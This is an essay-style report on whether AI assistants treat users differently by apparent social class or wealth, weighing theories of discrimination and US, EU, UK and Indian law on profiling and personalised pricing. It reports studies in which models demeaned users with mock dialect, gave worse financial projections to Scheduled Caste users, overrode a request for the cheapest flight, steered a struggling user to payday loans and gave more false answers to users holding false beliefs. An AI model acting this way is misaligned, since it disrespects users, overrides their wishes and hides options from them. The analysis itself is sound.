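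If an explanation is enough, discrimination can be direct or indirect. It is direct when the explanation involves representing the person as having the trait. For example, a model would discriminate directly if it estimated Robin's class and suggested a lower salary as a result. Discrimination is indirect when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages people with the trait more than others. Suggesting lower salaries after any conversation about budget travel would be indirect discrimination if poorer people talk about budget travel more. An audit can't distinguish the two, but steering experiments can help.

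Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that it is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that harm to people who are already badly off counts for more. In the standard counterexample, a man fires a woman because he dislikes women, but she finds a better-paid job and nobody learns his motive. Many people feel he still wronged her, which harm alone does not easily explain. A similar case would be an assistant that gives a poor user a lower salary target because of class, when the user ignores it and negotiates well.

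Eidelson (2015) argues that discrimination is wrong when it disrespects people as persons, which includes discounting their interests without justification when deciding how to treat them. A language model may have no attitude towards Robin, but the people who build and sell it make decisions about users. The philosopher Sophia Moreau treats indirect discrimination as a kind of negligence, in which an agent fails to give a disadvantaged group's interests the same importance as other people's. A company that knew its assistant gave poorer users lower salary targets, and did nothing about it, would fit that description.

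Deborah Hellman, another philosopher of discrimination, holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. An act demeans someone if it expresses that they have lower moral status and comes from someone with power over them. Claude's replies in mock dialect to less educated users expressed something like this. A list of cheaper laptops expresses very little, even if it serves the user badly. Critics ask whether a demeaning message matters apart from the harm it does or the attitude behind it. An assistant's power over its users is also debatable, though someone who relies on it to claim benefits is in a weak position.

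In a separate account, Hellman argues that indirect discrimination can compound an earlier injustice. The Indian experiment on financial advice may be an example. GPT-4o projected smaller gains for people from Scheduled Castes, whose lower average wealth is due in large part to centuries of exclusion.

### Whether class is like race or gender

Wealth differs from race and gender because it determines what a person can buy. A shop doesn't discriminate against Robin by charging the ordinary price for a laptop that Robin can't afford. In *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle*, Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) accept that charging a fair market price is not the problem, but argue that class resembles race in the ways that make discrimination wrong.

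In one example, a patient in a scruffy leather jacket visits a doctor in a working-class part of town. The doctor is curt until the patient mentions being a university professor. The doctor then chats about her daughter's university plans and looks at the file again, more closely. The patient's symptoms haven't changed, so the only reason for the extra care is that the doctor has learned the patient is a professor.

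Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen distinguish being short of money from having low social standing. The two usually go together but don't have to, and the writers cite Jiwei Ci's claim that material deprivation carried no stigma in Maoist China. In most societies, poor people face stereotypes of laziness and insulting names such as "chav". They also have to consider how others will react to their background when making decisions such as whether to go to university.

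Moreau argues that people lose deliberative freedom when they have to treat a trait as a disadvantage in this way. Assistants could cause a similar loss. If an assistant suggested a lower salary target because Robin mentioned double shifts, Robin would have to think about which parts of life to keep out of the conversation.

An audit can separate money from social standing by keeping users' finances the same and varying only signs of class background. If the answers still differ, affordability can't justify the difference, and the objection is much the same as it would be if the answers differed by race.

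If users don't state a budget, an assistant may guess what they can afford from signs of their social class. Many anti-discrimination laws don't cover class, but that doesn't settle whether treating users differently because of it is fair.

### Three questions from moral philosophy

Jin and colleagues suggest three questions for judging any case of implicit personalisation, each from a different tradition in moral philosophy.

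- Consequentialists judge acts by their results. They would ask whether the tailored answer does more good than the untailored one, for whom, and over what period.
- Deontologists judge acts by duties. They would ask whether using the person's background breaks a law or regulation, such as a rule on privacy or discrimination.
- Contractualists judge practices by whether people could agree to them. They would ask whether the community accepts the practice after discussion, and whether users know about it and have consented.

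In the consequentialist question, "good" could mean the user's satisfaction, the actual benefit to the user, the developer's income or social justice. These can conflict. For example, a developer might earn a commission when the assistant recommends a more expensive flight, even if a cheaper one would be better for the user. Jin and colleagues add that if a system stores information about someone's background, the assessment should cover how that information might be used later and who else might gain access to it.

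They regard tailoring as good when it matches an answer to the user's variety of English, as in the football example, and as bad when students who write in a non-standard variety get worse essays. Their third example is an assistant that gives more false answers to people who already hold false beliefs, which may please those people but harms society. When a user first stated a false belief, GPT-4's accuracy on a separate question fell from 89% to about 82%.

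The essay example is the closest to class, because Jin and colleagues used dialect as a sign of an underprivileged background. GPT-4 rewrote 518 essay prompts in African American English and in the English of second-language learners. Seven models then wrote essays from the prompts, and an automatic scorer graded them. The paper reports a disparity in only one model, Alpaca. But by its stated significance threshold, six of the seven models had at least one difference between varieties of English. The differences went in both directions, so the results don't show a general bias against non-standard English.

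The three questions are more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them. Recommending a cheap laptop to Robin may do some good and break no law, yet Robin never agreed to the assistant's guess about class or wealth. The legal question also covers only part of deontology, since a lawful practice can still fail to respect people. Jin and colleagues recommend judging each application separately. They also count it as a failure when an assistant leaves out desirable tailoring, so an assistant can't pass by ignoring everything it knows about the user.

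### Four tests and four cases

The objections to tailoring suggest four more specific tests for a change in an answer:

- **Endorsement:** Would the user accept the change if the assistant explained it?
- **Need:** Does the change follow this user's need, or a stereotype about people like them?
- **Options:** Does it add options or remove them?
- **Stated wish:** Does it override something the user asked for?

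The table applies them to four cases.

| Case | Endorsement | Need | Options | Stated wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A budget hotel, offered unasked | Some users would accept | Depends on the evidence | Adds one, unless it replaces others | No conflict |
| A business-class seat for someone who asked for the cheapest flight | Few would accept | Stereotype | Removes the cheapest, unless the list includes it | Overridden |
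| A simpler medical explanation | Many would accept plain wording | Depends on the evidence | Removes some if content is missing | Usually no conflict |
| A lower salary target | Few would accept | Stereotype | Removes the higher figure | Often no explicit wish |

Developers can compare transcripts from matched users to check whether an assistant removed options or overrode users' wishes. The other two tests require facts about users, and often the only way to get those facts is to ask them.

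Robin asks for a hotel in Chicago without giving a budget, and the assistant recommends a $70 motel. This suggestion responds to a need if Robin has just described being short of money, but it relies on a stereotype if the only clue is that Robin mentioned the bus. In both cases, the suggestion can still pass the options test if the assistant lists the motel alongside other hotels, because Robin is free to choose.

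Leaving out the other hotels would be worse, even if the assistant did so to protect Robin from overspending. Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Paternalistic Discrimination*, argue that treating a group differently for its own good can be disrespectful even when it works, because it denies its members the power over their own good that others have. They don't claim such treatment is always wrong overall.

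When groups face different risks, Midtgaard and Pedersen see a trade-off between protecting people equally and respecting their choices equally. Overspending is a bigger risk for Robin than for Jo, so hiding expensive hotels from Robin alone would put equal protection ahead of equal respect for their choices. An assistant can often avoid this trade-off by listing the motel first, showing each hotel's total cost and keeping the more expensive ones on the list.

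The business-class recommendation in the flight experiment's example is the clearest failure, because the assistant didn't follow the user's instruction. Listing the $91 seat beside the $601 one would have left the user a choice, but recommending the $601 seat would still have overridden the request. The assistant could have recommended the $91 seat and mentioned what an upgrade would cost.

The theories of discrimination conflict more than the tests do here. An extra $510 does little harm to a millionaire, so the objection based on giving priority to the worst off is weak. The seat doesn't demean the user either. A better objection is that the assistant gave too little weight to what the user had asked for, which applies whether the user is rich or poor.

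Many people would welcome a medical explanation in plain words, but fewer would accept "I made this simpler because you sounded uneducated." They may endorse the change but reject the reason for it, so the result of the endorsement test depends on how much the assistant says about its reason. Confusion about a term is good evidence that someone needs a simpler answer, and much stronger evidence than a spelling mistake.

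The endorsement and options tests can also conflict. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the plainer answers also left out more of the medical content. A patient might be pleased with such an answer without realising that a warning was missing. The options test should take priority here, because the patient can't judge information they never saw. If plain wording suits nearly everyone, an assistant could use it by default and add technical detail on request, without having to guess about the user.

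Robin asks what salary to request and gets a figure $5,000 below the one Jo gets for the same job and experience. Robin probably gave no instruction for the assistant to override, so the answer passes the stated-wish test. That test is useful for flights but weak for salaries, where users rely on the assistant to tell them what they could ask for. The need test works better here, because Robin has no need for a lower salary and the figure comes from an assumption about what people like Robin earn.

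Acting on that assumption could also help make it true. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen cite research by the sociologist Mike Savage and colleagues, who found that pay in the UK differs by workers' class background. If workers from poorer families ask for less because an assistant told them to, that gap could persist or grow.

Endorsement is less reliable here than it appears in the table. Most people would object to an explanation like "I suggested less because you mentioned double shifts." But someone who has been on low pay for years might think the lower figure is realistic and thank the assistant. In that case the need test should take priority, because Robin's low expectations don't change what the job pays.

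## What the law says about treating users differently by wealth

Anti-discrimination laws usually list protected grounds, which are traits that employers, landlords or shops may not use as a reason to treat people worse. Nearly every list includes race, but few include wealth or class, and the laws that do name them mostly bind governments. If an assistant suggests a lower salary to one user than to another purely because of class, the first user will rarely have a claim for class discrimination. Claims under laws on indirect discrimination, personal data or consumer protection are more likely to succeed.

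### Where wealth is a protected ground

In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in places such as hotels and restaurants, and in employment it also bans discrimination by sex. The Fair Housing Act covers all of these, plus disability and families with children. Neither law covers income or class. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments, not companies. Even for governments, the Supreme Court declined to treat poverty like race in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), a case about how Texas funded its schools.

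The Equal Credit Opportunity Act comes closest to prohibiting different treatment by wealth. It bars lenders from discriminating against applicants because any of their income comes from public assistance. The rule concerns the source of the income, not the amount. If two applicants each receive $2,000 a month, one from wages and the other from a federal disability benefit, a lender may refuse both because $2,000 is too little to repay the loan. It may not refuse only the second because the money is a benefit, though it may ask how long the benefit payments are likely to continue.

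The Act's implementing rules extend this ban to businesses that regularly refer people to lenders. A loan-comparison assistant that sent benefit recipients to more expensive lenders could therefore break it. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a general chatbot that occasionally names a bank.

European and international law formally go further. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including "social origin", "property" and "birth". Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, lists similar grounds and requires states' laws to protect people against such discrimination.

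Neither the Charter nor the Covenant gives Robin an easy case against a chatbot company. The Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. The EU directives that extend equal treatment to shops and services cover race, ethnic origin and sex, but not property. The Covenant binds states, and when the US ratified it in 1992, it declared that people could not rely on the treaty's main articles directly in American courts.

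Britain's Equality Act 2010 does not include class among its nine protected characteristics. Section 1 contains a separate socio-economic duty, which requires public bodies making strategic decisions to consider how to reduce the unequal outcomes that result from socio-economic disadvantage. The duty has applied in Scotland since 2018 and in Wales since 2021, and the government elected in 2024 promised to bring it into force in England. A Welsh council planning to run its housing service through an AI assistant might have to consider whether poorer tenants would get worse answers. The duty doesn't cover private companies, and individuals can't claim damages for a breach.

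Indian law protects people from discrimination by caste much more strongly than from discrimination by wealth. Article 15 of the Constitution prohibits the state from discriminating by caste, and its second clause also prohibits excluding people from shops, restaurants and hotels because of caste. In *Indian Medical Association v. Union of India* (2011), the Supreme Court read "shops" to include private providers of services. The clause could therefore be relevant to Mahajan's finding that GPT-4o projected smaller gains for people from Scheduled Castes. But it concerns access, and those users did get advice, so a court would have to extend it to the quality of a service. Article 15 does not list income as a ground, although a 2019 amendment lets the state reserve university places and public jobs for "economically weaker sections".

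### When a rule about wealth harms a protected group

Many countries' laws also prohibit some indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact. In the leading American case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than White ones, and the company couldn't show that the requirements measured ability to do the work.

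Rules about wealth can have the same effect, because wealth is unevenly distributed between groups. Suppose a letting company's assistant shows its flats only to people it guesses can afford the rent. Of 1,000 Black and 1,000 White users, 500 and 600 can actually afford it. The assistant guesses from wording and topics, and shows the flats to 360 Black users and 600 White ones. The ratio of the two rates is

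0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60.

American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. Housing law has no fixed threshold, but a gap this large would probably require an explanation. The company could say that it needs tenants who can pay, which is a legitimate aim. A rejected user might reply that the assistant could have asked people for their incomes. If users had answered accurately, the assistant would have shown the flats to 500 Black users and 600 White users, a ratio of 0.83. Asking serves the company's aim better and excludes fewer Black users, so the guess would be hard to defend.

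In the US, disparate-impact claims, which don't require showing an intent to discriminate, work mainly for jobs and housing. The Supreme Court has accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, but a civil rights law that covers contracts, including purchases, requires proof of intent. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping disparate impact from its credit rules. Individuals can still sue under the housing and employment statutes, which neither step repealed.

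In Europe, laws against indirect discrimination also cover ordinary goods and services. A shopping assistant that served poorer users worse could break British law if this put disabled customers, for example, at a particular disadvantage and the company couldn't justify it. The flight experiment can't show such an effect, because it assigned chronic illness to equal numbers of rich and poor users. Among real people, illness and poverty often occur together, so the same steering by wealth would affect ill people differently from healthy ones.

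### The EU's ban on exploiting economic vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act is unusual because it names economic circumstances and applies to private companies. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to a guide to the Act by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

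For a breach, someone must place the system on the EU market, put it into service or use it there, which is easy to show for a commercial assistant. The system must also exploit a vulnerability that comes from the person's situation. Finally, it must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The table applies the contested conditions to two findings about shopping agents.

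| Condition | More expensive flights for wealthy users | Payday loans for a user in financial trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable economic situation | No, wealth is not a vulnerability | Yes |
| Exploitation | No | Plausible, since the lender profits from an urgent need for cash |
| Material distortion | Possible if the agent hides a cheaper flight | Possible, but no real person made a decision |
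| Significant harm | Unlikely from one fare | Likely if the user takes an expensive loan |

The Act's preamble gives people in extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable group. A millionaire who ends up in business class clearly doesn't belong to such a group, and Robin may not either, since taking the bus is probably not a specific economic situation. The poor users in the flight experiment were in financial trouble, but the agents mostly showed them cheaper flights, which is hard to call exploitation.

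The best guidance on distortion is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines discuss it under the neighbouring ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), but both provisions use the same phrase about materially distorting behaviour. The Commission interprets this phrase as an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision, which includes knowing the available options. A minor influence isn't enough. An agent that leaves out all the affordable flights therefore comes closer to distortion than one that lists them last.

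The Commission also explains that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the distortion. A system might, for example, learn manipulative techniques from its training data. The agents steered users without instructions to do so, but a provider can't escape the ban just by showing that it never asked for the behaviour. It could still argue that serving poor people badly by accident does not exploit them.

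The payday-loan test is a much better fit. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission's examples include advertising predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. A company that told its assistant to promote payday lenders, as in the experiment, would be at serious legal risk in the EU. A regulator would still need evidence about the loans' terms and how the recommendations affected people's decisions, which an experiment with an invented borrower can't provide.

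### Profiles and guesses as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even when no one suffers significant harm. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, and lists predicting a person's "economic situation" as an example. An assistant that estimates a user's wealth from their inbox fits that definition.

Profiling is lawful if the company has a valid legal basis, such as consent, and meets the regulation's other requirements. The company must tell people how it uses their data, keep the data accurate, and avoid reusing it for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. A company may break that last rule if a user connects a mailbox so that an assistant can sort it, and the assistant then uses an overdraft warning in the mailbox to choose the user's flights. Much would depend on what the company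 told the user when they connected the mailbox.

Guesses can be personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a stored note that Robin "prefers cheap products" would be Robin's data, and Robin could ask to see it and have it corrected. Those rights are much harder to apply to an estimate that exists only in a model's activations while it writes one answer, because the company has no written record to hand over and a probe of the activations might misread the estimate.

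Article 9 sets stricter rules for sensitive categories of data, which include health, religion and ethnic origin but not wealth. The court held in 2022 that data can fall into these categories even when they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. An email about a disability benefit reveals something about health as well as income, so an assistant that used it to estimate spending power could come under the stricter rules.

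Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan has such an effect, but recommending a laptop almost certainly doesn't. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. An assistant that scored tenants for a landlord could therefore be covered even if the landlord formally made the choice. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025.

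People can also object to profiling under Article 21, and the company must stop if the profiling is for direct marketing. That might help a user whose apparent wealth determined which sponsored flight the assistant recommended, if the recommendation counts as marketing. The assistant could still recommend other flights.

### Laws on individual prices

American lawmakers have focused on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge people different prices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, began studying it in 2024, using its power to demand documents from companies. In January 2025, the FTC published staff summaries that describe the findings as initial (FTC, 2025).

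The study also covered steering. In one of the FTC's examples, reported in texfash's *Data Abuse* (2025), a company profiles a shopper as a new parent and shows more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. The example is hypothetical, and the law firm BCLP points out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that all the use cases in the staff's main report are too. The study is therefore better evidence of what pricing tools can do than of how often shops use them this way. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson objected that the agency had rushed out the summaries after receiving documents for only a couple of months.

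New York was the first state to act. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires sellers that set a price using a customer's personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, as reproduced by Public.Law, exempts insurers and many financial institutions and sets a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. A federal court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge because the notice is "plainly factual", according to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*.

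The notice tells customers that their data affected the price, but not which data or whether they are paying more than other people. Robin could get a discount and Jo a surcharge, and both would see the same notice.

Three more states passed laws in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) compares these laws. The table shows where the law stood in early December.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
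|---|---|---|
| New York, Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Requires a notice beside personalised prices | In force since 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Bans higher personalised food prices in large food shops and delivery services | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans personalised prices in retail and food delivery, with exceptions, and requires a notice from other businesses that raise prices this way | Starts 1 February 2027 |
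| New Jersey | Bans personalised prices for groceries and household basics, with exceptions | Starts 1 August 2027 |
| New York, One Fair Price Act | Would ban personalised prices for most goods and services | Passed in June 2026; the governor has until 31 December to act |
| California, AB 2564 | Would have restricted personalised prices in retail | Missed its final vote on 31 August 2026 |

Both chambers of California's legislature passed a surveillance pricing bill, but the Assembly didn't approve the final version in time to send it to the governor (Novak, 2026, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*). As of 19 November, Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign New York State's bill, and a business group was campaigning against it, arguing that it would stop companies from offering some personal discounts (Clark, 2026,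 *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The New York City Council passed its own ban on 12 November (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*).

The objection about discounts has some basis. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), permits discounts for broad groups such as veterans and teachers if customers identify themselves as members, but not if the company infers membership from other data. A shop could probably give Robin a low-income discount if Robin claimed it, but it couldn't lower the price based on messages that suggested Robin was poor. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) puts the maximum penalties at $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, or the profit from the violation if that is greater.

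Congress could still override the states. DLA Piper (2026) notes that, in a framework of 20 March, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". By August, federal efforts on surveillance pricing had gone no further than bills and a Senate hearing. Since 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell consumers when they personalise a price through automated decision-making.

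### When the assistant works for the buyer

Most pricing laws would not apply to the flight experiment, because the agents never changed a fare. New York's disclosure duty applies to whoever "sets the price". The One Fair Price Act would cover different prices "for the same goods or services", and an economy seat and a business-class seat are different services. New Jersey's definition includes prices that an algorithm has "recommended", but it concerns a price that varies between shoppers, not a choice between products, and it covers only groceries and similar goods.

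The New York bill could cover an assistant that worked for the seller. It covers service providers that act for a business, but exempts them unless they recklessly disregard that business's unlawful conduct. It would also prohibit disclosing personal data for the purpose of surveillance pricing. Suppose Jo's assistant tells an airline's booking system that Jo is wealthy, and the airline raises the fare. The airline would be setting a personalised price, and the assistant's provider could also be liable if it shared the information for that purpose. If the assistant revealed Jo's wealth by accident while asking for a better seat, the provider would have a good defence.

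Under general consumer law, the FTC can act against any unfair or deceptive business practice, no matter who sets the price. An assistant that described a $601 ticket as the cheapest when it had found one for $91 would be making a false statement. Leaving out the cheaper ticket is a harder case, because the FTC would have to show that the omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice.

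The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar test. As the European Commission explains in its AI guidelines, a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorted way. The directive also requires companies to label paid results when consumers search for products, which is a problem for assistants that recommend sponsored flights without mentioning the sponsorship. It is less clear how the directive applies to an assistant that earns no commission and sells only its own subscription, since its provider could argue that it isn't promoting anyone's flights.

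The law of agency might suit an assistant that buys things for a user better than any of these rules. A human agent who books travel for a client must follow the client's lawful instructions and may not secretly take a commission from the airline. Software can't owe such duties itself, so they would apply only if the company that provides it has agreed to act for the user, which its terms of service may deny. If courts recognised the duty, a wealthy user who asked for the cheapest flight and got business class could complain that the company had ignored an instruction, without proving discrimination or vulnerability.
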